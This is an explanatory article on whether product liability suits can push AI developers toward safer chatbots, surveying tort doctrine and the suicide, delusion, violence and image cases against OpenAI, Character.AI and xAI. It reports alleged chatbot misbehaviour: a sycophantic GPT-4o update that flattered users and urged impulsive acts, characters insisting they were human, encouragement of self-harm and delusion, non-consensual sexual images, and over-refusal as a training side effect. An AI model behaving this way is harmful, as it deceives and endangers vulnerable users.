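# Can Liability for Design Defects Make AI Models Behave More Safely?

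## How a product injury claim works, and how a chatbot's behaviour is designed

Product liability law allows a person injured by a defective product to recover money from the company that made or sold it. US courts developed it in the twentieth century for physical goods such as power tools, cars and drugs. In the 2020s, people who say that a chatbot harmed them or their children began to bring such claims against AI companies. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, which has learned to write plausible replies from an enormous body of text. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service, the plaintiffs in one group of these suits mainly allege that the developers designed a chatbot defectively, making it particularly unsafe for young users, and failed to warn of the risk.

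Whether product injury claims can make AI models safer depends partly on how these lawsuits work and partly on how developers determine what their chatbots will do.

### Tort law and its aims

Product liability is part of tort law, which determines when someone who injures another person or damages their property must pay compensation. The injured person brings the lawsuit, not a government prosecutor as in a criminal case. Most tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, so the same complaint about the same chatbot can have different outcomes in California and Florida.

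The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter conduct that may injure them, and to punish. Courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, only for especially egregious behaviour.

A lawsuit can compensate a family without deterring the company. The family may receive a large sum while the company goes on building its products exactly as before, perhaps because an insurer paid. If compensation were the only aim, lawsuits would be a poor way to pursue it. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* puts transaction costs at 20 percent in state workers' compensation programmes (excluding claimants' lawyers) and 15 percent in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, both proportionately much lower than in tort. It concludes that the case for the tort system has to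 rest on deterrence, fairness, or both.

The idea behind deterrence is that a company that pays for the injuries its products cause has a reason to prevent the ones it can prevent cheaply. Consumer advocates defend strong product liability on this ground. Manufacturers and their insurers answer that many judgments are unwarranted or excessive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). That complaint matters for safety as well as fairness, because a company that expects to lose whatever it does learns little about which designs to change when it loses.

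### Negligence, strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, such as when a driver hits someone while looking at a phone. The claimant has to show that the driver owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury.

Under strict liability, a person hurt by a defective product can recover from the maker even if the maker took every possible precaution. This rule grew out of mass production. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on California law, explains that buyers could no longer judge whether factory goods were sound and struggled to prove where in a long production process someone had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* that responsibility should lie wherever it would most effectively reduce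 the danger. In 1963 his court adopted strict liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the case of a man whose power tool threw a piece of wood at his forehead.

Strict liability still requires a defect, and products that work as they should can also hurt people. If a motorist drives a sound car into a shop, for example, the shopkeeper has no claim against the carmaker. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reproduces the definitions in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect.

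- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design. In one case a child suffered burns while playing with a disposable lighter of a type made with a child-resistant latch. The latch was missing when police recovered the lighter, and the court held that a jury could reasonably find this particular lighter to be "a lemon".
- A **design defect** is a danger built into the plan of the product, and so present in every copy. One driver suffered severe injuries when her car rolled backwards, because its transmission could appear to be in "Park" without having fully engaged. Under the Restatement, the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk.
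- A **failure to warn** is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. A household installed a smoke detector in a spot where smoke circulates poorly, and it did not function properly in a fire two days later. The maker's pamphlet did mention the danger, among many other warnings in seven pages of small, tight print.

A language model fits this scheme imperfectly. It may behave differently from its developer's published description, which resembles a departure from the intended design. But every user of that version talks to the same model, and the misbehaviour comes from how the developer trained it rather than from a fault in one unit. Design and warning are more natural headings, and chatbot plaintiffs have mainly used those. A design claim also puts the defendant at greater risk, because if it succeeds, it calls the whole product line into question.

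Strict liability is also weakest for design claims. Many courts apply it in full to manufacturing defects but judge designs by a standard close to negligence, weighing what a safer design would have cost. The two competing tests for design defects are the consumer expectations test, based on what ordinary users expect, and the risk-utility test, based on a design's dangers and benefits. Claimants therefore tend to plead both negligence and product liability, and the type of claim can decide a case. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The jury did not consider the product liability claims in that case because the judge had held that social media platforms are not products.

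Whatever the label, a product claimant generally has to prove that:

- the defendant sold a product, and did so as a business;
- the product was defective when the defendant sold it;
- the claimant suffered an injury;
- the defect caused that injury, both in the sense that the injury would not have happened without it and in the sense that the link was not too remote.

The second item is more complicated for software than for a lighter. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of a single model, GPT-4o, within about a year. A claimant would therefore need to establish which version was running when the harm occurred.

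### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks the court for a remedy. The defendant can respond by asking the court to end the case because the allegations, even if true, would not support a legal claim. This request is called a motion to dismiss, or a demurrer in California state courts.

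News coverage often misreads rulings on a motion to dismiss. The judge does not weigh evidence at this stage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a leading chatbot case, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida stated that it took the plaintiff's allegations as true "for the purposes of this Order". The complaint only had to contain enough facts to make the claim "plausible on its face". So when a judge lets a suit against an AI company go ahead, the judge has not found that the model was defective, that it caused the harm, or even that events took place as the complaint describes them.

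Such a ruling can also go unreviewed for a long time. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary of the case by the free-speech group FIRE. Much of the early law on chatbots consists of decisions by single trial judges, which other courts can reject.

If the case survives, the next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. This can be the most important stage of a design claim, because the best evidence about a design is usually in the maker's own files. In the rolling car case, the plaintiff showed that the manufacturer knew of the transmission problem and had changed later models. The equivalent in an AI case would be internal test results, or messages in which staff discussed a model's behaviour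 before releasing it.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a case goes to trial only if the parties have not settled and the judge has not dismissed it or granted summary judgment. At trial, the plaintiff has to persuade the jury by a "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains as more likely than not. The loser can then appeal to a higher court, which mainly looks for legal errors. Its rulings bind the courts below it.

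Many cases end before a court decides whether the design was defective. Judges encourage settlement, which can pay the claimant without such a decision. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that lawsuits over health-related AI, including those over chatbots and young users, were generally at an early stage and had produced no findings on the merits.

### How developers shape what a chatbot does

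Developers shape a chatbot's replies indirectly, through training, rather than writing them in advance. The model first learns to predict words from a body of text called the training data. This produces a base model that can imitate almost any kind of writing, and further training turns it into an assistant with a fairly stable manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this further training. The company first fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Choosing how much weight to give each signal is a design decision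 in the ordinary sense.

OpenAI wrote that account after getting the weights wrong. In April 2025, its update to GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or safety. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The new version did well on the company's standard tests and the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for this kind of record in discovery.

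Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the text in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind revisions or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and it can never cover every situation users will create.

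Other choices take effect only once the model is in use. A system prompt is a set of instructions given to the model before a conversation starts. Memory carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Classifiers are smaller AI models that scan conversations for signs of trouble. Anthropic uses one to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and show the user a banner pointing to human help. Age checks limit who can use the service, and they vary in strength. In late 2025 Anthropic asked Claude.ai users to affirm that they were 18 or over, used classifiers to flag those who revealed that they were younger, and was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs.

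### Changing the model, or putting controls around it

Some of these measures change the model itself and others don't. Spending on training data, on fine-tuning and ratings, and on a written specification to guide them counts as alignment investment when it is meant to make the model behave as intended. Classifiers, banners, warnings and age checks are outer controls, which leave the model unchanged. Memory is a product feature, not a safeguard, although a limit on memory would be an outer control. System prompts are harder to place, but they fit better among the outer controls because a developer can rewrite one in an evening without altering anything the model has learned. Anthropic lists them with training, under model behaviour, because they affect what the model writes.

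OpenAI used both routes in the same week. Late on a Sunday night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. Neither step was the slower kind of alignment investment, in which a developer finds out why a model misbehaves and trains the next one differently.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example of that slower kind. The researchers found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations in which users sought personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. It was sycophantic more often when users pushed back. To create new training data, the team built artificial scenarios around that kind of pressure, had the model produce two answers to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against the constitution.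 The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Much else changed between the two models, and the researchers say they cannot attribute the drop to the new training data.

A developer that trains a model hard against one failure may well annoy many people who were never at risk. When Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may already have been sycophantic, the small Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37 percent of the time and the larger Opus 4.5 only 10 percent. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found in testing that users could experience this as excessive. Over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, is a similar side effect.

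In practice, companies combine the two kinds of measure so that one safeguard may catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. Product liability law does not rank one kind above the other. A missing age check can support a design claim, and in principle a badly chosen reward signal can too. A developer that wants to avoid the next lawsuit can therefore choose which kind to spend money on, and may favour a banner because it is quicker to build than a better-behaved model.

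If developers have to pay for the harm their chatbots do, they might retrain the models to cause less of it. They might also add a filter, block younger users, buy more insurance, or treat the payments as a cost of doing business and carry on.

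## The lawsuits against chatbot makers and where they stand

By December 2026, people had sued chatbot makers over suicides, delusions, killings, bad medical advice and sexual images. Character.AI and Google have settled with several families, but a search of court news up to early December found no ruling on whether any chatbot's design was defective. The accounts come mostly from the plaintiffs and their lawyers, and no jury has tested them. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it misled the public about safety, which they can prove without showing a defect.

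| Harm alleged | Case | Court | Latest step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Florida | Settled, January 2026 |
| Self-harm | *Raine*, *Lacey*, *Shamblin*, *Enneking* and *Fox v. OpenAI* | California coordinated proceeding | No demurrer ruling or trial date |
| Delusion | *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Irwin v. OpenAI* | California coordinated proceeding | No demurrer ruling or trial date |
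| Delusion and self-harm | *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Federal, California | Judge refused to pause or dismiss, April 2026 |
| Killing of a parent | *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | California coordinated proceeding | No demurrer ruling or trial date |
| University shooting | *Joshi v. OpenAI* | Federal, Florida | OpenAI has moved to dismiss |
| Bad medical advice | Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI | California state court | Complaint filed |
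| Sexual images | *St. Clair v. xAI* | New York | Complaint filed, January 2026 |
| Deception and defect | Florida's suit against OpenAI | Florida state court | Injunction request, September 2026 |
| Deception | Suits by eight other states against OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Complaints filed, October 2026 |

### Self-harm

Megan Garcia brought the first of the death cases in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. She alleged that he had first become dependent on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, the company's two founders, and Google. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised her lawyers, summarises her argument that the company made the app unsafe for children by designing its characters to feel human.

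In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, treating the app as a product for the design claims. In July she refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as did families with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms, so other developers can learn little from the settlement about what a defective design might cost them. Because the case settled, no appeal court will review the judge's ruling.

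Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that he died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, and that the design of GPT-4o was to blame. The *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) describes seven more suits filed against OpenAI that November. It was published by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped to bring those seven suits.

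Four of the seven were over suicides. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the dead as Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. Three of them were adults, so a better age check would not have kept them off ChatGPT. If their families are right about the cause, a safeguard would have had to work in conversations with distressed adults to protect them.

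All four families also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a criminal statute can count as negligence in a civil suit, a theory called negligence per se. The families could still win on this theory if their design claims fail.

Families filed more such suits in 2026. A Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "flourishing" and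 "eudaimonia", ancient Greek for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. A classifier that detects talk of self-harm might well miss the early part of such a conversation.

### Delusion

The other three plaintiffs from November 2025, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over psychological harm to themselves. In the petition that Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) later granted, they and the bereaved families allege that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a strong tendency to affirm whatever users felt, and that it built the product to prolong conversations. They say these choices made people dependent on the chatbot and led it to mirror distorted beliefs when it should have challenged them.

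OpenAI's account of its sycophantic April 2025 update gives this theory some support. But OpenAI withdrew that update within days, and each plaintiff has to show that the version they used caused the harm.

Two of the October 2026 suits make similar claims. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Tech Justice Law says that both developed psychosis over several months of using ChatGPT and are now recovering. A claim can also involve both delusion and self-harm. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and then encouraged him to attempt suicide.

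### Violence against others

Some of the people harmed may never have used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after several months of conversations with ChatGPT. In December 2025, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued it in federal court. Both plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT accepted and built on his paranoid beliefs.

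OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the Lyons case or pause it until the state case was over, but he refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that under the Colorado River doctrine, a federal court may defer to a parallel state case only in "exceptional" circumstances.

Seeborg reasoned, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that whether the model encourages delusions in a way that leads a user to harm someone else is not necessarily the same question as whether it leads the user to harm himself. The failure-to-warn claims might differ too, because they depend on which risk OpenAI knew or should have known about. Seeborg did not decide whether the model was defective, but his ruling keeps the federal case open, so a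 federal judge could rule on GPT-4o's design before the California state courts do.

Other suits concern mass shootings. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a woman alleges in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying the company could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

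The law firm Edelson (2026) represents plaintiffs suing over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew about the shooting eight months in advance and chose not to tell the police. This allegation concerns what the company did with information it already had, so OpenAI could address it with a new rule on when staff call the police, without changing the model.

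### Medical advice and sexual images

Claims over medical advice are closer to an ordinary complaint about an unreliable product. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him wrong and dangerous answers about his health, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. More accurate answers might prevent this kind of harm, and so might more consistent referrals to a doctor.

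The image cases involve Elon Musk's xAI and its chatbot Grok. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok produced sexual images of her without her consent when other users asked for them, and her lawyers argue that Grok is not a reasonably safe product. Other people who say that Grok made such images of them have brought proposed class actions in California. Because the image itself is the injury, these plaintiffs, unlike the families in the suicide cases, don't have to show that a conversation changed how somebody thought or acted.

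### The coordinated California cases

California lets one judge handle similar cases from different counties. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. They were *Raine*, the seven from November 2025, *First County Bank*, and three newer suits called *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. Five began in Los Angeles County, five in San Francisco, and one each in San Diego and Alameda. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, unlike in a class action.

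The seven November plaintiffs asked for the cases to be coordinated under one judge. They argued that the cases involved the same version of the same product, and that a single judge could manage the "terabytes" of evidence and avoid contradictory rulings. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it.

Coordination makes each early ruling more consequential. If one judge decides that ChatGPT cannot be a product, a dozen families could lose their strict liability claims at once, and the opposite ruling would expose OpenAI to all of those claims. Murphy also named the First Appellate District to review the trial judge's decisions. An appeal there could produce binding precedent, which *Garcia* never did.

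It also caused delay, because Murphy paused all twelve cases until the court system assigned a trial judge to the group, and barred any further challenge to the complaints in the meantime. Lawyers kept adding cases. Tech Justice Law expected the *Habib*, *Hill* and *Works* suits to join the proceeding, and a fourth suit from the same week, *Gates*, is likely to join too.

A search of court news up to early December 2026 found no decision on the merits and no trial date in the coordinated cases, in *Lyons* or in Florida's suit. It also found no ruling on a demurrer in the coordinated cases. Whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible was still an open question when KQED reported on the San Francisco families on 1 December.

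### Suits by state attorneys general

Consumer protection laws let a state sue a company for deceiving the public or treating it unfairly. The state does not have to prove that the product was defective, and it usually does not have to show that the product injured a particular person. It can ask for civil penalties and for an injunction, a court order requiring the company to do something or stop doing something.

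On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It filed in Highlands County and also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida will therefore have to prove a defect for part of its case. It seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If the court counted 100,000 users as separate violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. State prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation after reading the accused Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

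In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Such an order would restrict model development directly, whereas damages influence it only by making unsafe models more expensive. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under deliberation.

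Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are the same, but each sued in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action that a mother brought in federal court on 13 October also concerns this data collection. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

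The states describe many of the same harms as the families do, including suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, but they cite them as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. OpenAI could comply with part of a deception ruling by changing what it tells parents, without retraining any models. Unlike the other states, Iowa also brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

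## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

Strict liability applies only to products. Someone injured by a service normally has to prove negligence, and courts do not generally treat ideas as products. So before asking whether ChatGPT's design was defective, a court has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In California the judge decides this as a question of law, so a family can lose its strict liability claims before a jury hears them.

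Developers have good reason to prefer that chatbots be classified as services. The "product" label triggers a well-developed set of rules that some people would call "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Precedent also favors developers, because courts have typically viewed software as a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) considers it unclear whether judges will extend strict liability to language models.

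Classifying a chatbot's replies as speech would help developers far more than classifying the chatbot as a service. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and if it fully covers the replies, it could block negligence claims as well as product claims.

### Mushroom books, charts and software

The leading case on whether ideas count as products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. Mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on a reference book to identify safe wild mushrooms. They sued the publisher in strict liability and lost. The court distinguished the physical book, which could be a product, from its contents, which were "pure thought and expression".

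Section 19 of the Restatement (Third), published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Services do not count, even when a business sells them. The drafters took no position on software, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023). They noted, however, that commercial law treats mass-market software as goods and software written for one customer as a service.

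Courts have exempted navigation charts from the rule about ideas. In a 1985 case over a plane crash, a California appeal court applied strict liability to a chart that omitted the highest land near an airport. Pilots and ships' captains use charts as instruments, and an error in a chart is unambiguous. Even for charts, the Restatement's drafters would have preferred to treat errors as misrepresentations.

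A user may rely on a chatbot's medical advice as a pilot relies on a chart, but the advice, like the mushroom book, is prose about a complicated subject and is often open to argument. The Florida pastor who says ChatGPT misled him about his health therefore has a harder product claim than a parent who complains about a missing age check.

### The *Garcia* order

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its app was a service. Florida law gave the judge, Anne Conway, little guidance, because the state follows an older Restatement that lists examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but never defines the term. Other courts had refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in video games, films and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and had disagreed about whether it applied to social media.

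In the closest Florida case, a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit the plaintiff, who blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it.

Conway found both kinds of complaint in Megan Garcia's case. Garcia objected to content, such as the characters' sexual conversations with her son and their remarks about suicide. She also objected to the design of the app, which did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent material. Its characters had human mannerisms, such as stuttering, writing "Uhm" and displaying the dots that appear when a person is typing, and they often insisted that they were real people.

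Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reasoned that even if the harm to Sewell ultimately came from the conversations, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

This reasoning favours plaintiffs. Almost every harmful conversation depends on some design choice, just as the harm in *Winter* depended on a publisher's choice of what to print. If that link were enough, the rule about ideas would rarely apply. Conway limited the reasoning's reach by listing particular features, but she did not say which of them a jury could consider, or how it should separate them from the words on the screen. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the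 order as confirmation that courts are extending design-centred analysis from social media to chatbots, but one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss is limited evidence of that.

### Judge Kuhl's ruling on social media

In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles had already reached the opposite conclusion about social media. In the coordinated California cases against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, she held that the platforms were not products, and she gave three reasons.

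The first concerned the origins of strict liability, which courts created partly because buyers of factory goods had no direct dealings with the manufacturer. Social media users, however, deal directly with the platform. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had built the harmful features deliberately, so nobody needed a special rule for unforeseen defects.

Her second reason was that the tests for a defective design assume a fairly fixed product with a known purpose, such as a lawnmower, which everyone expects to cut grass. On social media, a grandmother may want pictures of her grandchildren while a business wants customers, so Kuhl saw no single set of expectations or benefits to measure the design against. Her third reason was that the platforms adapted to each user over time. She thought it more natural to call this a course of conduct and ask whether the companies had behaved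 with reasonable care.

Kuhl also declined to decide the question on policy grounds. She reasoned that strict liability makes injuries easier to prove and spreads their cost, but that these advantages would justify treating virtually any tort as a product case.

Judge Kuhl let a general negligence claim go ahead, and the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. But she rejected the strict liability claims. She also rejected the claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn, because the plaintiffs had framed them in the terms of product law. This could matter to the families suing OpenAI. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* pleads both strict liability and negligence, each once for the design and once for the lack of warnings. A judge who followed Kuhl closely could reject all four claims and leave the Raines to plead ordinary negligence instead.

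Much of Kuhl's reasoning fits ChatGPT at least as well as it fits Instagram. People use ChatGPT for homework, coding, companionship and medical questions, and its replies depend on what each person types. When the social media plaintiffs pointed to a common algorithm, Kuhl replied that users did not experience it in a uniform way. The same reply applies to the argument that all ChatGPT users talk to the same underlying model.

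Her argument about deliberate features fits the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update less well. OpenAI did not intend it, and an ordinary user could hardly have detected it beforehand or shown who had been careless. It looks much more like the hidden defects in mass-produced goods for which courts invented strict liability.

### Judging one feature at a time

A month after Kuhl's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided the same question in the parallel federal litigation. She criticised both sides for an "all or nothing" approach. She rejected the plaintiffs' arguments that the apps were tangible because they made phones vibrate, and that downloading one was like buying a storage box from a shop. She also gave little weight to the fact that the companies employed "product managers". But she did not accept that the whole dispute was about content.

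Instead, she went through the alleged defects one by one. For each, she considered whether the feature resembled something in physical goods and whether the complaint depended on what users saw or read. Age checks and parental controls counted as products, because medicine bottles and televisions have locks to protect children. So did limits on screen time, which resemble timers and alarms. She also let the plaintiffs challenge the obstacles to deleting an account, a process that has nothing to do with ideas and that users complete without help from staff.

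The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contrasted these claims with an earlier case against Netflix, in which a family blamed a girl's death on a series about suicide and on Netflix's promotion of it to children. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed that case because the family would have had no claim without the show.

Her method works well for the controls around a chatbot, such as age checks and time limits. It is much harder to apply to the model itself, because no familiar household object flatters its owner or encourages a delusion. A cautious plaintiff will therefore focus on the controls. Successful claims would give a developer a reason to improve those controls, but little reason to retrain the model.

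Neither California ruling binds the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, because both came from trial courts. SCOCAblog urges California courts to treat platform features as products, continuing the tradition of consumer protection that produced strict liability. Kuhl would answer that negligence already offers that protection. She may be right for plaintiffs with good evidence of carelessness. Whether a chatbot counts as a product matters most to a plaintiff who can show that a model was dangerous but not that anyone at the company should have known it.

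### The company that supplied the model

Google did not run Character.AI, but Garcia sued it as a component supplier, much as a car crash victim might sue the company that made the brakes. Under Florida law, a plaintiff can win such a claim by showing either that the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or that the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and that this integration made the product defective.

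Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to the start-up's model and brought the founders back. Conway held that Google would not be liable as a component supplier merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But she let the component claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had built the first version of the model underlying Character.AI, and had supplied cloud computing and specialised chips without which the app could not have existed. The alleged defect was the language model's human-like character, so Conway accepted at this early stage that a trait of the model itself could be a defect.

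She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to Google employees' research on the dangers of its models.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that the component ruling could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build on its model. Developers might respond by offering only their own apps, which would concentrate the industry further. The order does not go quite that far, because Conway relied on Google's unusually close involvement. But a supplier of a defective part can be liable without such involvement. If a court found a widely used model defective, its developer could face claims from users of every app built on it.

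The company behind an app can add a filter or an age check, but it often has limited power to change how the underlying model behaves. Component liability would have an advantage for safety because it would put some of the cost on the developer that trained the model and can train the next one differently. *Garcia* settled before any court tested the idea on evidence.

### The First Amendment defence

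Character Technologies and Google argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway accepted that a company may rely on its customers' rights, as the Supreme Court had let a beer vendor do when it challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who could not buy its beer. The defence then depended on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

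According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company cited Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". On this view, it does not matter that no human wrote the words. Garcia's lawyers replied with a 1980s case about a talking cat, and Conway cited it in a footnote to support the point that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights.

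Older media cases help the developers. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit that blamed a song for a listener's suicide. The family could not show that the musicians had intended the song to cause imminent suicides, or that it was likely to. In 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors. It reasoned that video games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do. A conversation with an invented character on Character.AI arguably does the same.

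Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The defendants had compared chatbots with games and social media but had not explained what made them alike. She took speech to be expressive, and drew on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI system. Conway left the question open for later in the case, but because the case settled, she will never answer it.

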